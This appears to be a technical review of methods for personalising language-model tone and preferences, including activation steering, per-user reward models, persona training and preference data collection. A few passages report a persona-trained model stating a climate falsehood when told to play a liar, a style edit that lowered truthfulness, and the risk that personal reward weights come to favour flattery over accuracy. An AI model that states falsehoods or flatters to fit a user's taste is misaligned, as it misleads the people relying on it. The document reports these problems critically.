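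Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, ran 10,000 harmless instructions through a model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt asking for a style. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the results:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{style}}(x) - h_{\text{neutral}}(x)\big], \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

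Here $h$ is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Each layer gives a candidate direction, and a GPT-4 grader picked the one that best produced the style.

The developer can add the direction while the model is running:

$$h' = h + d\,\hat r$$

The strength $d$ can differ for every user and every message, and a negative value pushes towards the opposite style. Xu and Sheng wrote the direction into the weights instead. They changed each matrix $W$ through which a layer adds to the activations:

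$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

This multiplies the part of the layer's output along the style direction by $1+\alpha$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The best values of $\alpha$ were mostly between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit more than doubled that component. Reversing the sign with $\alpha = 1$ would remove the component. Developers can also mix styles by adding their directions together.

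Xu and Sheng compared the edit with other methods on Llama 3 8B, averaging over eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4o graded the replies.

| Method | Quality, out of 10 | Replies in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit, α = 1 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Weight edit, tuned α | 7.13 | 95% |
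| Weight edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

In Xu and Sheng's figures, the system prompt did better than the edit on both quality and following the style, although they write that the edit matches it on quality and follows the style much more reliably. The edit also needs careful tuning, since a slightly low $\alpha$ halved its success. Its clearest advantage was in mixing styles, where it produced pessimistic poetry 95% of the time, while a system prompt for mixed styles succeeded 75% of the time.

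They also argue that prompts lose their effect in long conversations. In their test, the model could hold 8,192 tokens, and the system deleted the oldest text first. At about turn 36 it deleted the system prompt, and the style disappeared. The edited model kept its style throughout. But the test mainly shows that a system shouldn't delete its own instructions. Many current models can also hold far more text. For example, Anthropic offered a million-token context window in beta with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

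The edit lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by more than three points in both models tested, though other knowledge and reasoning scores fell by no more than about one. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edit makes a model slightly more likely to state unverified claims confidently. The style disappeared when the model refused a harmful request. A single direction could produce a broad manner but not a detailed character, such as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids.

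Steering requires access to the model's internals, so ChatGPT users can't do it. A weight edit also gives the same style to everyone who uses that copy of the model, whatever the topic. If Leah's employer edited its payroll assistant to be concise, the assistant would be just as concise when she asked about bees. Adding the direction at run time would allow a different strength for each topic, but the system would then need a way to detect the topic and choose the strength.

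A steering direction can also introduce unwanted traits. To get a concise style, Xu and Sheng told the model to use 50 words or fewer and focus solely on the question. A direction derived from that prompt may therefore suppress unrequested warnings as well as small talk.

### Letting users control the strength

Leah could choose the steering strength herself. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for users to do this with 14 people in the United States and Canada. The researchers steered the content of recommendations, such as budget versus luxury or touristy versus hipster, so the study is evidence about the controls and not about tone. To find each direction, they had GPT-4o write replies for people at both ends of a scale and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

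Participants first rated their own preferences, then did a different task with each of four chatbots built on Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were planning a trip, choosing a gift, looking for restaurants and picking recipes. The first chatbot responded only to what participants typed. The second had a slider for steering strength, from −100 to 100. The third asked participants to choose between pairs of replies for two or three rounds and set the strength from their answers. The fourth adjusted the strength whenever a participant sounded dissatisfied.

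| Control | Correlation between stated taste and replies | Setting on the correct side of neutral | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 0.03 | – | – |
| Slider | 0.46 | 86% | 6 people |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 86% | 3 people |
| Learning from messages | 0.14 | 57% | 5 people |

Calibration has the highest correlation, but it may not be the cause. The strength it set had almost no relation to what the chatbot then recommended (0.04). One participant's answers produced a strong budget setting, but he then kept asking for diamonds and designer brands. Participants may have got suitable replies by typing what they wanted.

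Participants liked different controls for different reasons. Those who preferred the slider valued direct control and an immediate effect. One said it let her hold one dimension fixed and adjust the rest by talking. Others doubted that they and the chatbot meant the same thing by a word like "luxury", a problem calibration avoids by showing examples. One participant compared calibration to an eye test, while another found it extra work for no immediate benefit. Some found it natural for the chatbot to learn from their messages, but one person felt judged when it inferred a taste she didn't have. Several wanted to see and correct whatever a chatbot had inferred.

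On average, people rated the slider about the same as typing. Calibration scored significantly higher than typing for satisfaction and for how well people expected the chatbot to remember their preferences, but not for control or likelihood of using it again. Steering scored clearly higher than typing on all four questions only when Bo and colleagues used each person's favourite of the three steering controls. That comparison favours steering, because the best of three ratings tends to be higher than a single rating even if people answer at random.

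None of these controls solves Leah's problem. If she moves a slider to "brief" for payroll, she has to remember to move it back for questions about bees. If she calibrates on work questions, the setting will be wrong for her weekend questions. A chatbot that learns from her messages might become terse after she complains about a long payroll answer and stay terse when she asks about swarming. Some participants raised the same difficulty. One didn't want a request from a month ago to affect today's conversation, and another wanted personalisation only for certain things.

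### When a learned predictor is worth its cost

An instruction is enough when users can say what they want and the model can recognise the situation. Both are true for Leah, so one paragraph of instructions will probably serve her better than a profile or a slider. Profiles are worth adding for people with stable tastes who won't write instructions, as long as the system records the situation along with the taste. Activation steering suits a developer who controls the model and needs a blend of tones or a precise strength that prompting doesn't produce.

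A learned predictor, trained to estimate which reply a particular user will prefer, earns its cost when people in the same situation want different things and haven't said so. In the earlier example of grief and technical questions, the best rule based on the situation gave people their preferred tone in 66% of conversations. The predictor could improve at most the other 34%, and instructions would fix some of those more cheaply. Training one is worthwhile if

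$$N\,v\,(p_{\text{predictor}} - p_{\text{cheap}}) > C$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $v$ is the value of getting the tone right in one of them, each $p$ is the share of conversations in which a method picks the tone the user prefers, and $C$ is the extra cost of collecting data, training and running the predictor. An improvement from 66% to 69% would mean 300,000 better-matched conversations out of ten million, but only 300 out of 10,000.

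Developers can estimate both shares from a pilot by holding back some of each user's choices and measuring how often each method predicts them. They should compare against the best cheap method available, and the candidates should include an ordinary reward model trained on the same platform's data. In the SynthesizeMe study, several personalised methods were more accurate than a judge given no information about the user, but less accurate than that kind of reward model.

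## Training reward models that predict each user's preferences

A reward model trained only on one person's choices would need far more of them than most people will make. In tests with simulated users, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Methods that need only ten or twenty assume that tastes differ in only a few ways, and that a model can learn those ways from other people's choices.

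### A weighted sum of shared directions

The usual form of this assumption is that a user's reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_j w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a short list of scores for reply $y$ in conversation $x$, shared by all users, and $w_u$ is the set of weights for user $u$. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to each user separately, with $r_u$ as the score. Recommender systems have long predicted people's taste in films similarly.

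Suppose $\phi$ has two entries, warmth and brevity, and two types of user are equally common. Chatty users have weights (1, −1), so they like warmth and dislike brevity. Terse users have weights (−1, 1). A new user chooses a warm, long reply over a cool, brief one, and the feature difference between the two replies is (1, −1).

For a chatty user, the warm reply scores 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 points higher, so the chance of choosing it is 88%. For a terse user, it scores 2 points lower, so the chance is 12%. Both types were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the new user is chatty rises from 50% to 88%.

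Each further choice of the same kind multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Three such choices give odds of about 403 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If the user picks the warm reply twice and the brief one once, the brief choice cancels one of the warm ones and the probability is 88% again.

We can learn a lot about a user from a few choices here because the example assumes that we already know the two directions and that only two types of user exist. Real systems have to learn the directions, and their users can have any mixture of weights.

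### LoRe: many users, one set of directions

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing reward model, which represents each reply as 4,096 numbers just before its final layer. LoRe keeps those numbers unchanged and learns a matrix that converts them into two to 50 scores, which serve as $\phi$. Training adjusts the matrix and all the users' weights together to maximize the probability of the choices those users made. For a new user, LoRe keeps the matrix fixed and fits only that user's weights.

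LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. A terse user can't have a weight of −1 on warmth, so the model needs a direction that rewards coolness. If one direction rewards "warm and long" and its opposite rewards "cool and brief", weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reproduce the predictions in the example exactly.

Bose and colleagues tested how often LoRe correctly predicted the choices of people who hadn't contributed to the directions. They compared it with an ordinary reward model built on the same 4,096 numbers.

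| New users | Choices used to fit each user's weights | Ordinary reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Raters of summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

In the Reddit test, the system had learned from 100 choices by each of 20 other raters. With 150 choices from each, the ordinary model improved to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%, so part of LoRe's advantage came from making better use of scarce data. The PRISM result is remarkable for four choices per person, but Lee, Kweon and colleagues found no advantage on PRISM when they re-ran LoRe on a model with 0.6 billion parameters (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026).

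### PReF: choosing which questions to ask

Shenfeld and colleagues call their version personalisation via reward factorisation, or PReF. It allows negative weights, and it learns the directions in three steps:

1. The system puts the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table, gives every user some starting weights and every pair some starting scores.
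2. A neural network learns to produce those scores from the text, so that it can also score replies that aren't in the table.
3. Training adjusts the network and the weights together to fit the choices better, with a penalty on large weights.

The starting point matters because the weights and the scores multiply each other, and training from a random start gave erratic results. The penalty is there because doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. For the same reason, there is no single correct set of directions to recover from the data, and a direction may not match any trait that has a name. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main patterns by comparing the replies at either extreme. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

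With the directions fixed, fitting a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression. PReF also picks the comparisons that the user sees. If $\Delta\phi$ is the feature difference between two replies, it looks for the pair with the largest

$$\Delta\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \Delta\phi, \qquad H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_s^{\top} + cI$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted probability of the choice in past question $s$ and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. $H$ records how much the earlier answers have revealed in each direction, so the formula favours directions that they have left uncertain. After several choices between warm, long replies and cool, brief ones, PReF would offer a warm, brief reply against a cool, long one. That question couldn't separate the chatty type from the terse type, who are both indifferent, but it would identify someone who likes warmth and brevity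 together. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

PReF's table needs many people to judge the same pairs of replies, but few datasets include such overlapping judgements. PRISM doesn't, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the participants and fill in the missing judgements.

They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights and the last 15 tested them, though the volunteers didn't know this. Each test pair contained a GPT-4o reply and a revision of it that PReF had picked from a pool of revisions in random styles. The personalised revision won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

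This result is encouraging because PReF learned its directions entirely from simulated users and had only 15 choices from each real one. Some volunteers preferred the personalised reply nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the directions covered only a few traits. But the test doesn't show how much of the 67% came from matching the individual, because the revisions might have appealed to anyone. A revision picked for a different volunteer would have been a better comparison than the unrevised reply.

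### When one person has two tastes

Both methods give each user a single set of weights. But Leah, the payroll manager, has the terse type's weights at work and the chatty type's when she asks about her bees. If her first three choices are all about bees, the system will assign a 99.8% probability to her being the chatty type. It will then predict an 88% chance that she wants the warm, long reply to a payroll question, when the true chance is 12%.

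A mixed history doesn't distinguish Leah from a chatty user. Two choices for the warm reply and one for the brief reply could come from a chatty user who once picked the brief reply for some other reason, or from Leah after two questions about bees and one about payroll. In either case, the system would be 88% sure that the user is the chatty type.

More data can make this worse. Suppose 60% of Leah's choices concern bees. She will pick the warm reply about 58% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12), so after 100 choices a system limited to the two types will assign almost all its probability to her being chatty. A system that can fit any weights will settle near (0.15, −0.15), which describes someone with almost no preference, although Leah has a strong preference every time.

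The shared scores can fix this because $\phi$ takes the conversation as an input. Let $s(x)$ be 1 when the conversation is about bees and −1 when it is about payroll, and use four features instead of two:

$$\phi(x,y) = \big(\text{warmth},\ \text{brevity},\ s(x)\times\text{warmth},\ s(x)\times\text{brevity}\big)$$

Leah's weights are now (0, 0, 1, −1) whatever she asks about. Someone who is terse everywhere has (−1, 1, 0, 0). The developer can instead keep two features and let the weights depend on $x$, with $w_u(x) = a_u + s(x)\,b_u$. Multiplying this out gives the same scores, so it is the same model written differently.

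This doubles the number of weights to learn, and PReF's questions would have to come from both situations. A sensible compromise is to penalise $b_u$ more heavily than $a_u$, so that the system treats a user as consistent across situations until several choices suggest otherwise. Tastes that everyone shares, such as wanting less cheer after a death, can be represented by a direction in $\phi$ on which every user has about the same weight, so the system doesn't have to learn them again from each new user.

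A learned $\phi$ could capture features like these if the training data included enough people like Leah, but the LoRe and PReF experiments didn't test whether it does. Lee and colleagues leave adapting to the query for future work.

### Keeping track of doubt

After one choice, the new user in the example has an 88% chance of being chatty. A system that assumes the user is chatty will predict an 88% chance of the same choice next time. Allowing for the possibility that the user is terse lowers this to 79% (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). LoRe and PReF both predict from a single best estimate of the weights, so their predictions can be overconfident for users who have made few choices.

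Bose and colleagues describe an earlier method, variational preference learning (2024), in which a network called an encoder turns a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, with some randomness to account for uncertainty. The reward model takes that list as an extra input. This avoids fitting weights for each new user, and the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum. But the method gained little from longer histories. In tests on simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that its replies beat unpersonalised ones 78% of the time after five choices and 80% after both ten and twenty. PReF's win rate rose from 77% to 85% over the same range.

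Lee and colleagues combine an encoder with shared directions. Their encoder turns each past comparison $i$ into an estimate $\mu_i$ of the user's position in a space of preferences, with a variance $v_i$ that expresses doubt. The system then merges the estimates, giving the more certain ones more weight:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / v_i}{\sum_i 1/v_i}, \qquad v_u = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/v_i}$$

Each shared direction also has a position and a variance, and a user's weights depend on how close the user is to each position. During training, the method gives less influence to comparisons on which the directions conflict.

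For new users, this method predicted 95.1% of choices in the simulated test where users had very different tastes, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary reward model. On PRISM, accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%, but the predicted probabilities became more reliable. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7.

The merging formula doesn't fully solve Leah's problem, because $v_u$ depends on the number of comparisons and the doubt about each one, but not on whether they conflict. If two comparisons each have a variance of 1, the merged variance is 0.5 whether both are at +1 or one is at +1 and the other at −1. The merged position is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the system would be as confident about a midpoint that never matches Leah's preferences as about a position both comparisons support. Lee and colleagues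 do report that a user with varied tastes got a higher variance than a more consistent user with the same number of comparisons, but under this formula the difference must come from the doubt about the individual comparisons.

### Written criteria for each situation

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses preferences that change with the situation. The paper gives the example of a person who wants brief replies while driving and more expressive ones at leisure. P-GenRM is a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring replies. Given a user's past choices and the current question, it describes what the user probably wants in this situation, turns that description into weighted criteria, and scores each reply against them. A developer can therefore read why a reply scored well, which is hard to do with a list of learned weights.

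Training has three stages. P-GenRM first imitates evaluations that OpenAI's o3 model wrote and the researchers filtered for quality. Reinforcement learning then rewards P-GenRM for picking the reply that the user chose and, at half the weight, for covering preferences that the user stated but the model hadn't seen. The last stage adds more of the difficult cases and rewards only correct picks.

The method can also use information about similar users. Zhang and colleagues group the written descriptions into 50 clusters, which they call user prototypes. To score a reply, the system can write several evaluations for the user and others based on similar people in the same cluster, then add the two averages. On the hard Chatbot Arena comparisons that the SynthesizeMe study had selected, an ordinary reward model trained on the same platforms' data was right 67.2% of the time. A single evaluation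 by the 8-billion-parameter version of the method was right 72.7% of the time, and using sixteen evaluations for the user plus eight for similar users raised that to 75.9%. On PRISM, the three figures were 63.3%, 65.3% and 68.1%.

Data from similar users, or neighbours, is useful only as a supplement to the user's own. Evaluations based only on eight neighbours were right 66.9% of the time on Chatbot Arena, and using sixteen neighbours alongside sixteen of the user's own did slightly worse than a single evaluation.

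Zhang and colleagues also tested whether writing a new persona for each situation helps. They gave o3 either SynthesizeMe's fixed persona or instructions to write one for the question at hand. On PRISM, accuracy was 58.5% with the fixed persona and 63.9% with the new one. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. This is the most direct evidence among these methods that modelling the situation helps, although the instructions also asked for explicit criteria, which may account for some of the gain. The drawback is that 24 written evaluations take much more computing than one multiplication by $w_u$.

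### Do models learn from choices placed in the prompt?

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to include the user's past choices in its prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that models make poor use of this history. They trained reward models with past choices in the prompt, then swapped the labels so that chosen replies appeared as rejected and rejected replies as chosen. The swapped history described a user with the opposite taste, but 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

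The models did use the history. On one dataset, including it raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new examples was only 53%, so the models had apparently learned shortcuts, such as which subjects a user asked about, instead of which replies the user liked.

Their remedy is test-time training, which changes some of the model's own weights for each user at the time of use. Let $k$ be the numbers that one layer computes at the end of a reply. For each past choice, the method shifts that layer's weights so that replies resembling the chosen one score higher and replies resembling the rejected one score lower. In the simplified one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the history changes the score gap between two new replies, A and B, by

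$$\eta\,c \sum_i \big(k_i^{\text{chosen}} - k_i^{\text{rejected}}\big)\cdot\big(k_A - k_B\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the shift and $c$ is a constant. This is another weighted sum, with $k$ as the shared features and the total of the past differences as the user's weights. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so the history must push the prediction the other way. In the experiment, swapping them changed 78% of the predictions that had been right. The method's accuracy on new examples was 75%, on the dataset where pasting the choices into the prompt gave 53%.

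The models had only 0.5 billion and one billion parameters, and the users were artificial. Larger models may make better use of a user's history. Past choices did help the 70-billion-parameter judge in the SynthesizeMe study, though that study didn't include a label swap. A developer who relies on choices in the prompt can easily run the swap test. Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, because some replies are better for almost anyone, but if nearly all of them do, the model isn't using the choices.

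### From a score to a reply

A personalised reward model only scores replies, so the chatbot needs some way to act on the scores. The simplest is best-of-N with $r_u$ as the score. It requires no retraining, so Shenfeld and colleagues could use a version of it with GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. But it can only return what the chatbot drafts. If 5% of drafts are blunt, ten drafts will include a blunt one only about 40% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this by asking for different styles when they built PReF's pool of replies.

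A developer with access to the weights can train a language model, or policy, that takes the user's weights or profile as an input. The objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF except that $r_u$ replaces $r$, and at the time of use the model writes only one reply. Bose and colleagues describe an alternative that trains one model $\pi_j$ for each shared direction. If a user's weights add up to one, the exponential tilt implies that the ideal model for that user is a blend:

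$$\pi_u(y\mid x) \propto \prod_j \pi_j(y\mid x)^{w_{u,j}}$$

The blend applies to the probabilities of whole replies, so a system that mixes the models one token at a time only approximates it. Such a system also has to run all the models at once.

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to follow personas using ordinary preference data, which doesn't identify who made each choice. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B pairs of replies from this data and had it describe a person who would prefer each one. When someone asks whether brownies would suit a school cake drive, a person who values simplicity might prefer the chosen reply, a plain yes, while a practical person might prefer the rejected reply, which mentions packaging. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, adding to each prompt the persona that matched the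 chosen reply.

They compared this model with one trained by ordinary DPO that received the same personas only when it was used. An LLM judge found the persona-trained model's reply better tailored in 43% of comparisons and worse in 29%. The benefit was larger for personas inferred from rejected replies; these personas describe less common tastes. In a pilot, ten computer science students wrote their own personas and rated the persona-trained model's replies as more personal and about equally good at answering the question.

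The same training can make a model follow a persona too closely. When the persona described a liar who wanted to mislead others, the model's answer to a question about global warming was that the rate of warming had been decreasing. A persona should be able to change the tone of that answer but not the facts.

A company that doesn't want to run a separate version for every user may be able to use just a few. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible set of weights. This can work because the same policy serves users with similar weights well. The algorithm lays out a grid of weights and trains a policy for a point only if it can't show that an existing policy is good enough there. At the end, it removes redundant policies. In their experiments, the portfolios generally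 came closer to the optimum than portfolios of the same size based on evenly spaced or random weights.

The accompanying theorem puts only a loose bound on the portfolio's size. With two rewards, a proportional error of up to 10% and a small additional fixed error, the bound is about 1,100 policies, and it grows exponentially with the number of rewards. In practice, the search and the pruning have to keep the number down. A small portfolio could also serve as a menu of presets, letting people who can't state their weights choose from sample replies. If the rewards depend on the situation, one preset could be terse at work and chatty elsewhere, which is what Leah wanted and couldn't get from ChatGPT's menu.

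### Individual tastes and common rules

These methods assume that a model should learn individual preferences. Gârbacea (2026) defends this assumption in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a reward averaged over many people describes an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, neither group is wrong, but a model trained on their pooled choices will always give the 40% the kind of answer they don't want.

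The argument is strongest when several traits are involved. If a default follows a 60% majority on formality, length and warmth, and people's tastes on the three are independent, all three settings will suit only 22% of users (0.6³), and about 6% will dislike all three. Gârbacea adds that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, so a developer who pools them is choosing whose taste counts, usually that of the English-speaking, Western and educated people who supply most of the data.

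Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. That would be true of a perfect predictor. But suppose a predictor picks the right tone for 88% of each group in the 60–40 example. The share of users who get the tone they want rises from 60% to 88%, but 12% of the majority now get the wrong tone, although the default would have suited them. Letting users see and override the prediction would reduce that loss.

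A more serious objection is that some norms should be the same for everyone. A weighted sum treats a taste for flattery like a taste for short sentences. If one learned direction tracks accuracy, a user who keeps choosing pleasant falsehoods could get a low weight on it, or a negative one in PReF. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation carries risks such as filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps universal safety constraints and adapts only within them. In a reward model, that could mean rejecting every draft that fails a common standard of accuracy and safety, and using $w_u$ only to choose among the rest.

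That answers much of the objection, but someone still has to decide what the common standard covers, and people disagree about that too. Gârbacea's example of caveats is a hard case, because some caveats are a matter of style while others are needed to make the answer true, and a user who dislikes caveats will tend to reject both kinds.

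## The data that personalisation needs

A personalised reward model can only learn differences that appear in its training data. If the data contain no examples of one person choosing brief replies at work and chatty ones at home, a better model won't learn that pattern either. Researchers built most public datasets for other purposes, so a developer who wants to predict which tone people prefer will probably have to collect some new data.

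### What to record

The basic unit is a comparison made by someone who makes many of them in different situations. Here is an invented record for Leah:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | User 0417, the same code in all her records |
| Situation | Work, routine question, pay run due today |
| Message | "Why does my overtime column show #####?" |
| Reply A (cool) | "The column is too narrow. Double-click the right edge of its header to widen it." |
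| Reply B (warm) | "Easy fix! The column's just too narrow. Double-click the right edge of its header to widen it." |
| Content check | Same diagnosis, same advice |
| Order shown | B, then A |
| Instructions | "Choose the reply you would rather receive" |
| Choice | A, slightly |
| Reason | "Don't need the cheering" |

The replies differ in warmth and hardly at all in length or content, so the choice between them is evidence of a preference about warmth. The record includes the deadline because Leah's message doesn't mention it. The reason for the choice helps because one choice can have many explanations. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes the evidence from individual examples as often partial, ambiguous and noisy. It adds that a simple average over a user's examples is adequate only if context doesn't matter. Otherwise a system has to learn how the user's preferences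 vary with context.

The replies also have to differ enough. Developers usually get candidates by sampling a model several times, which tends to produce near-copies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much sampled replies differ in values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled replies included one that leaned towards traditional values, so people who wanted such a reply usually couldn't choose it. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies with diverse values in a single prompt, the figure rose to 60%. Other models learned a range of values better from data made this way with one model than from replies sampled from 21 models.

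The same method should work for tone, though that study did not test it. A developer could ask for four versions of one answer: warm and brief, warm and long, cool and brief, and cool and long. Comparing all four keeps a preference for warmth from being mistaken for a preference for length.

### How many choices per person

Zhang and colleagues tested how the accuracy of P-GenRM, their model that writes criteria for each situation, depends on the number of past choices it has for each user:

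| Past choices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

The benchmark was the SynthesizeMe study's set of hard Chatbot Arena comparisons, which covers 131 users. Accuracy stopped rising at three choices, so Zhang and colleagues used three throughout. But the standard errors are around two points, and the plateau may be specific to P-GenRM, because the SynthesizeMe judge kept improving up to 15 choices on data from the same site.

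The table also doesn't show how many choices a system needs when a user's taste varies by situation. P-GenRM draws past choices at random from a user's history, and the accuracy is an average over whatever those users happened to ask. Suppose a system needs three choices from each situation. If 60% of Leah's comparisons concern bees and 40% concern payroll, she has to make 12 to have a 90% chance of providing enough of both. If only 5% of someone's conversations are about bad news, it takes 60 comparisons on average to collect three from those conversations, which may be the ones where tone matters most. Seeking out comparisons in each important situation takes far fewer comparisons than waiting for those situations to come up.

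The number of choices needed also varies a lot between tasks. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the UserAlign method asked about 34 questions to reach a win rate of 86% on one task and about five to reach 85% on another. A pilot should therefore plot accuracy against the number of choices separately for each situation.

### Asking a new user questions

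A new user has no history, which recommender-system researchers call the cold-start problem. The chatbot can ask about preferences, and it can ask fewer questions if it knows which preferences tend to go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE that learns these patterns from other people's complete preference profiles. It treats a new user as having an unknown type $z$ and updates its beliefs after each answer with Bayes' rule:

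$$P(z \mid H_t, x) \;\propto\; P(v_t \mid a_t, z, x)\; P(z \mid H_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $a_t$ is the latest question, $v_t$ is the answer, and $H_t$ is everything asked and answered so far. Types gain probability if they made the answer likely and lose it otherwise.

Suppose casual and formal users are equally common, and 90% of casual users but only 10% of formal ones want a conversational tone. If a new user wants a conversational tone, the probability that they are casual rises from 50% to 90%. Suppose also that 70% of casual users and 10% of formal ones like humour. The probability that the new user likes humour then rises from 40% to 64%, even though the chatbot hasn't asked about this.

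One way that CAPE chooses questions is by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the type:

$$I(v_c; z) = \mathbb{H}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbb{H}[z \mid v]$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it equals 1 bit when two types are equally likely. The question about conversational tone removes 0.53 bits of this uncertainty on average. A question about worked examples removes none, because half the users of each type want them, even though its answer is just as hard to predict.

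In one of the paper's examples, CAPE first asks two simulated users about conversational tone. The first strongly wants it and is asked about humour next, while the second strongly doesn't want it and is asked about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's preferences. A questioner trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

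Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four kinds of problem. An LLM judge scored how well the final answers suited each simulated user. In the table, 0 is the score for an answer written with no preference information, and 100 is the score for one written with the user's full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
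| Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE's five questions gained only four to six points over asking nothing and assuming average tastes. Most of the benefit of questioning came from the learned patterns, since random questions did as well with six turns as chosen ones did with five. Real users would also give less consistent answers than simulated ones. Few would answer five questions for a small task such as widening a spreadsheet column, though one question at the start of a long project is easier to justify.

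CAPE also needs complete profiles to learn from, so somebody has to answer all the questions first.

### Whose tastes the data must include

Adding people doesn't help much if they all differ in the same way. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies this for the weighted-sum reward model, in which user $u$ scores a reply as $w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Suppose a system has learned the shared scores $\phi$ with an error $g(x,y)$. The error changes user $u$'s score by $w_u \cdot g$. Averaging the square of this over users gives

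$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(w_u \cdot g)^2\big] = g^{\top} G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big]$$

If the result is zero, the error leaves every user's score unchanged, so no amount of data from these users can reveal it. Kang's condition requires the quantity above, averaged over prompts and replies, to stay above some fixed positive amount for every wrong model that has the users' weights nearly right but would still pick worse replies. This means the users' weights must span the reward directions that can change the best reply. It is enough for $G$ to have full rank, which means that every direction affects at least one user's score.

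When the condition holds, a system that always acts on its current best estimate loses a limited total amount of reward, however long it runs. Kang also proves that when the condition fails, the worst-case loss for a broad class of learning methods grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

The earlier chatty and terse users show how weights can fail to span two dimensions. With warmth and brevity as the features, chatty users have weights (1, −1) and terse users (−1, 1), so

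$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (1,1)\; G \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

Suppose a warm, brief reply has true features (1, 1), but the system has learned (0, 0) for it. Both types of user score the reply 0 under either set of features, so more data from them wouldn't expose the mistake. A new user who likes both warmth and brevity, with weights (1, 1), would score the reply 2, but the system would predict 0. Including some users like this in the original data would have fixed the error.

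The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users. Their scores must be weighted sums of the kind the system fits, and their choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to several replies. The possible models must form a closed and bounded set and vary smoothly. For every prompt, each user's best reply must also beat the next best by a clear margin. That last assumption is doubtful for tone, where people are often nearly indifferent. Kang's evidence comes from simulations, the main one with ten users.

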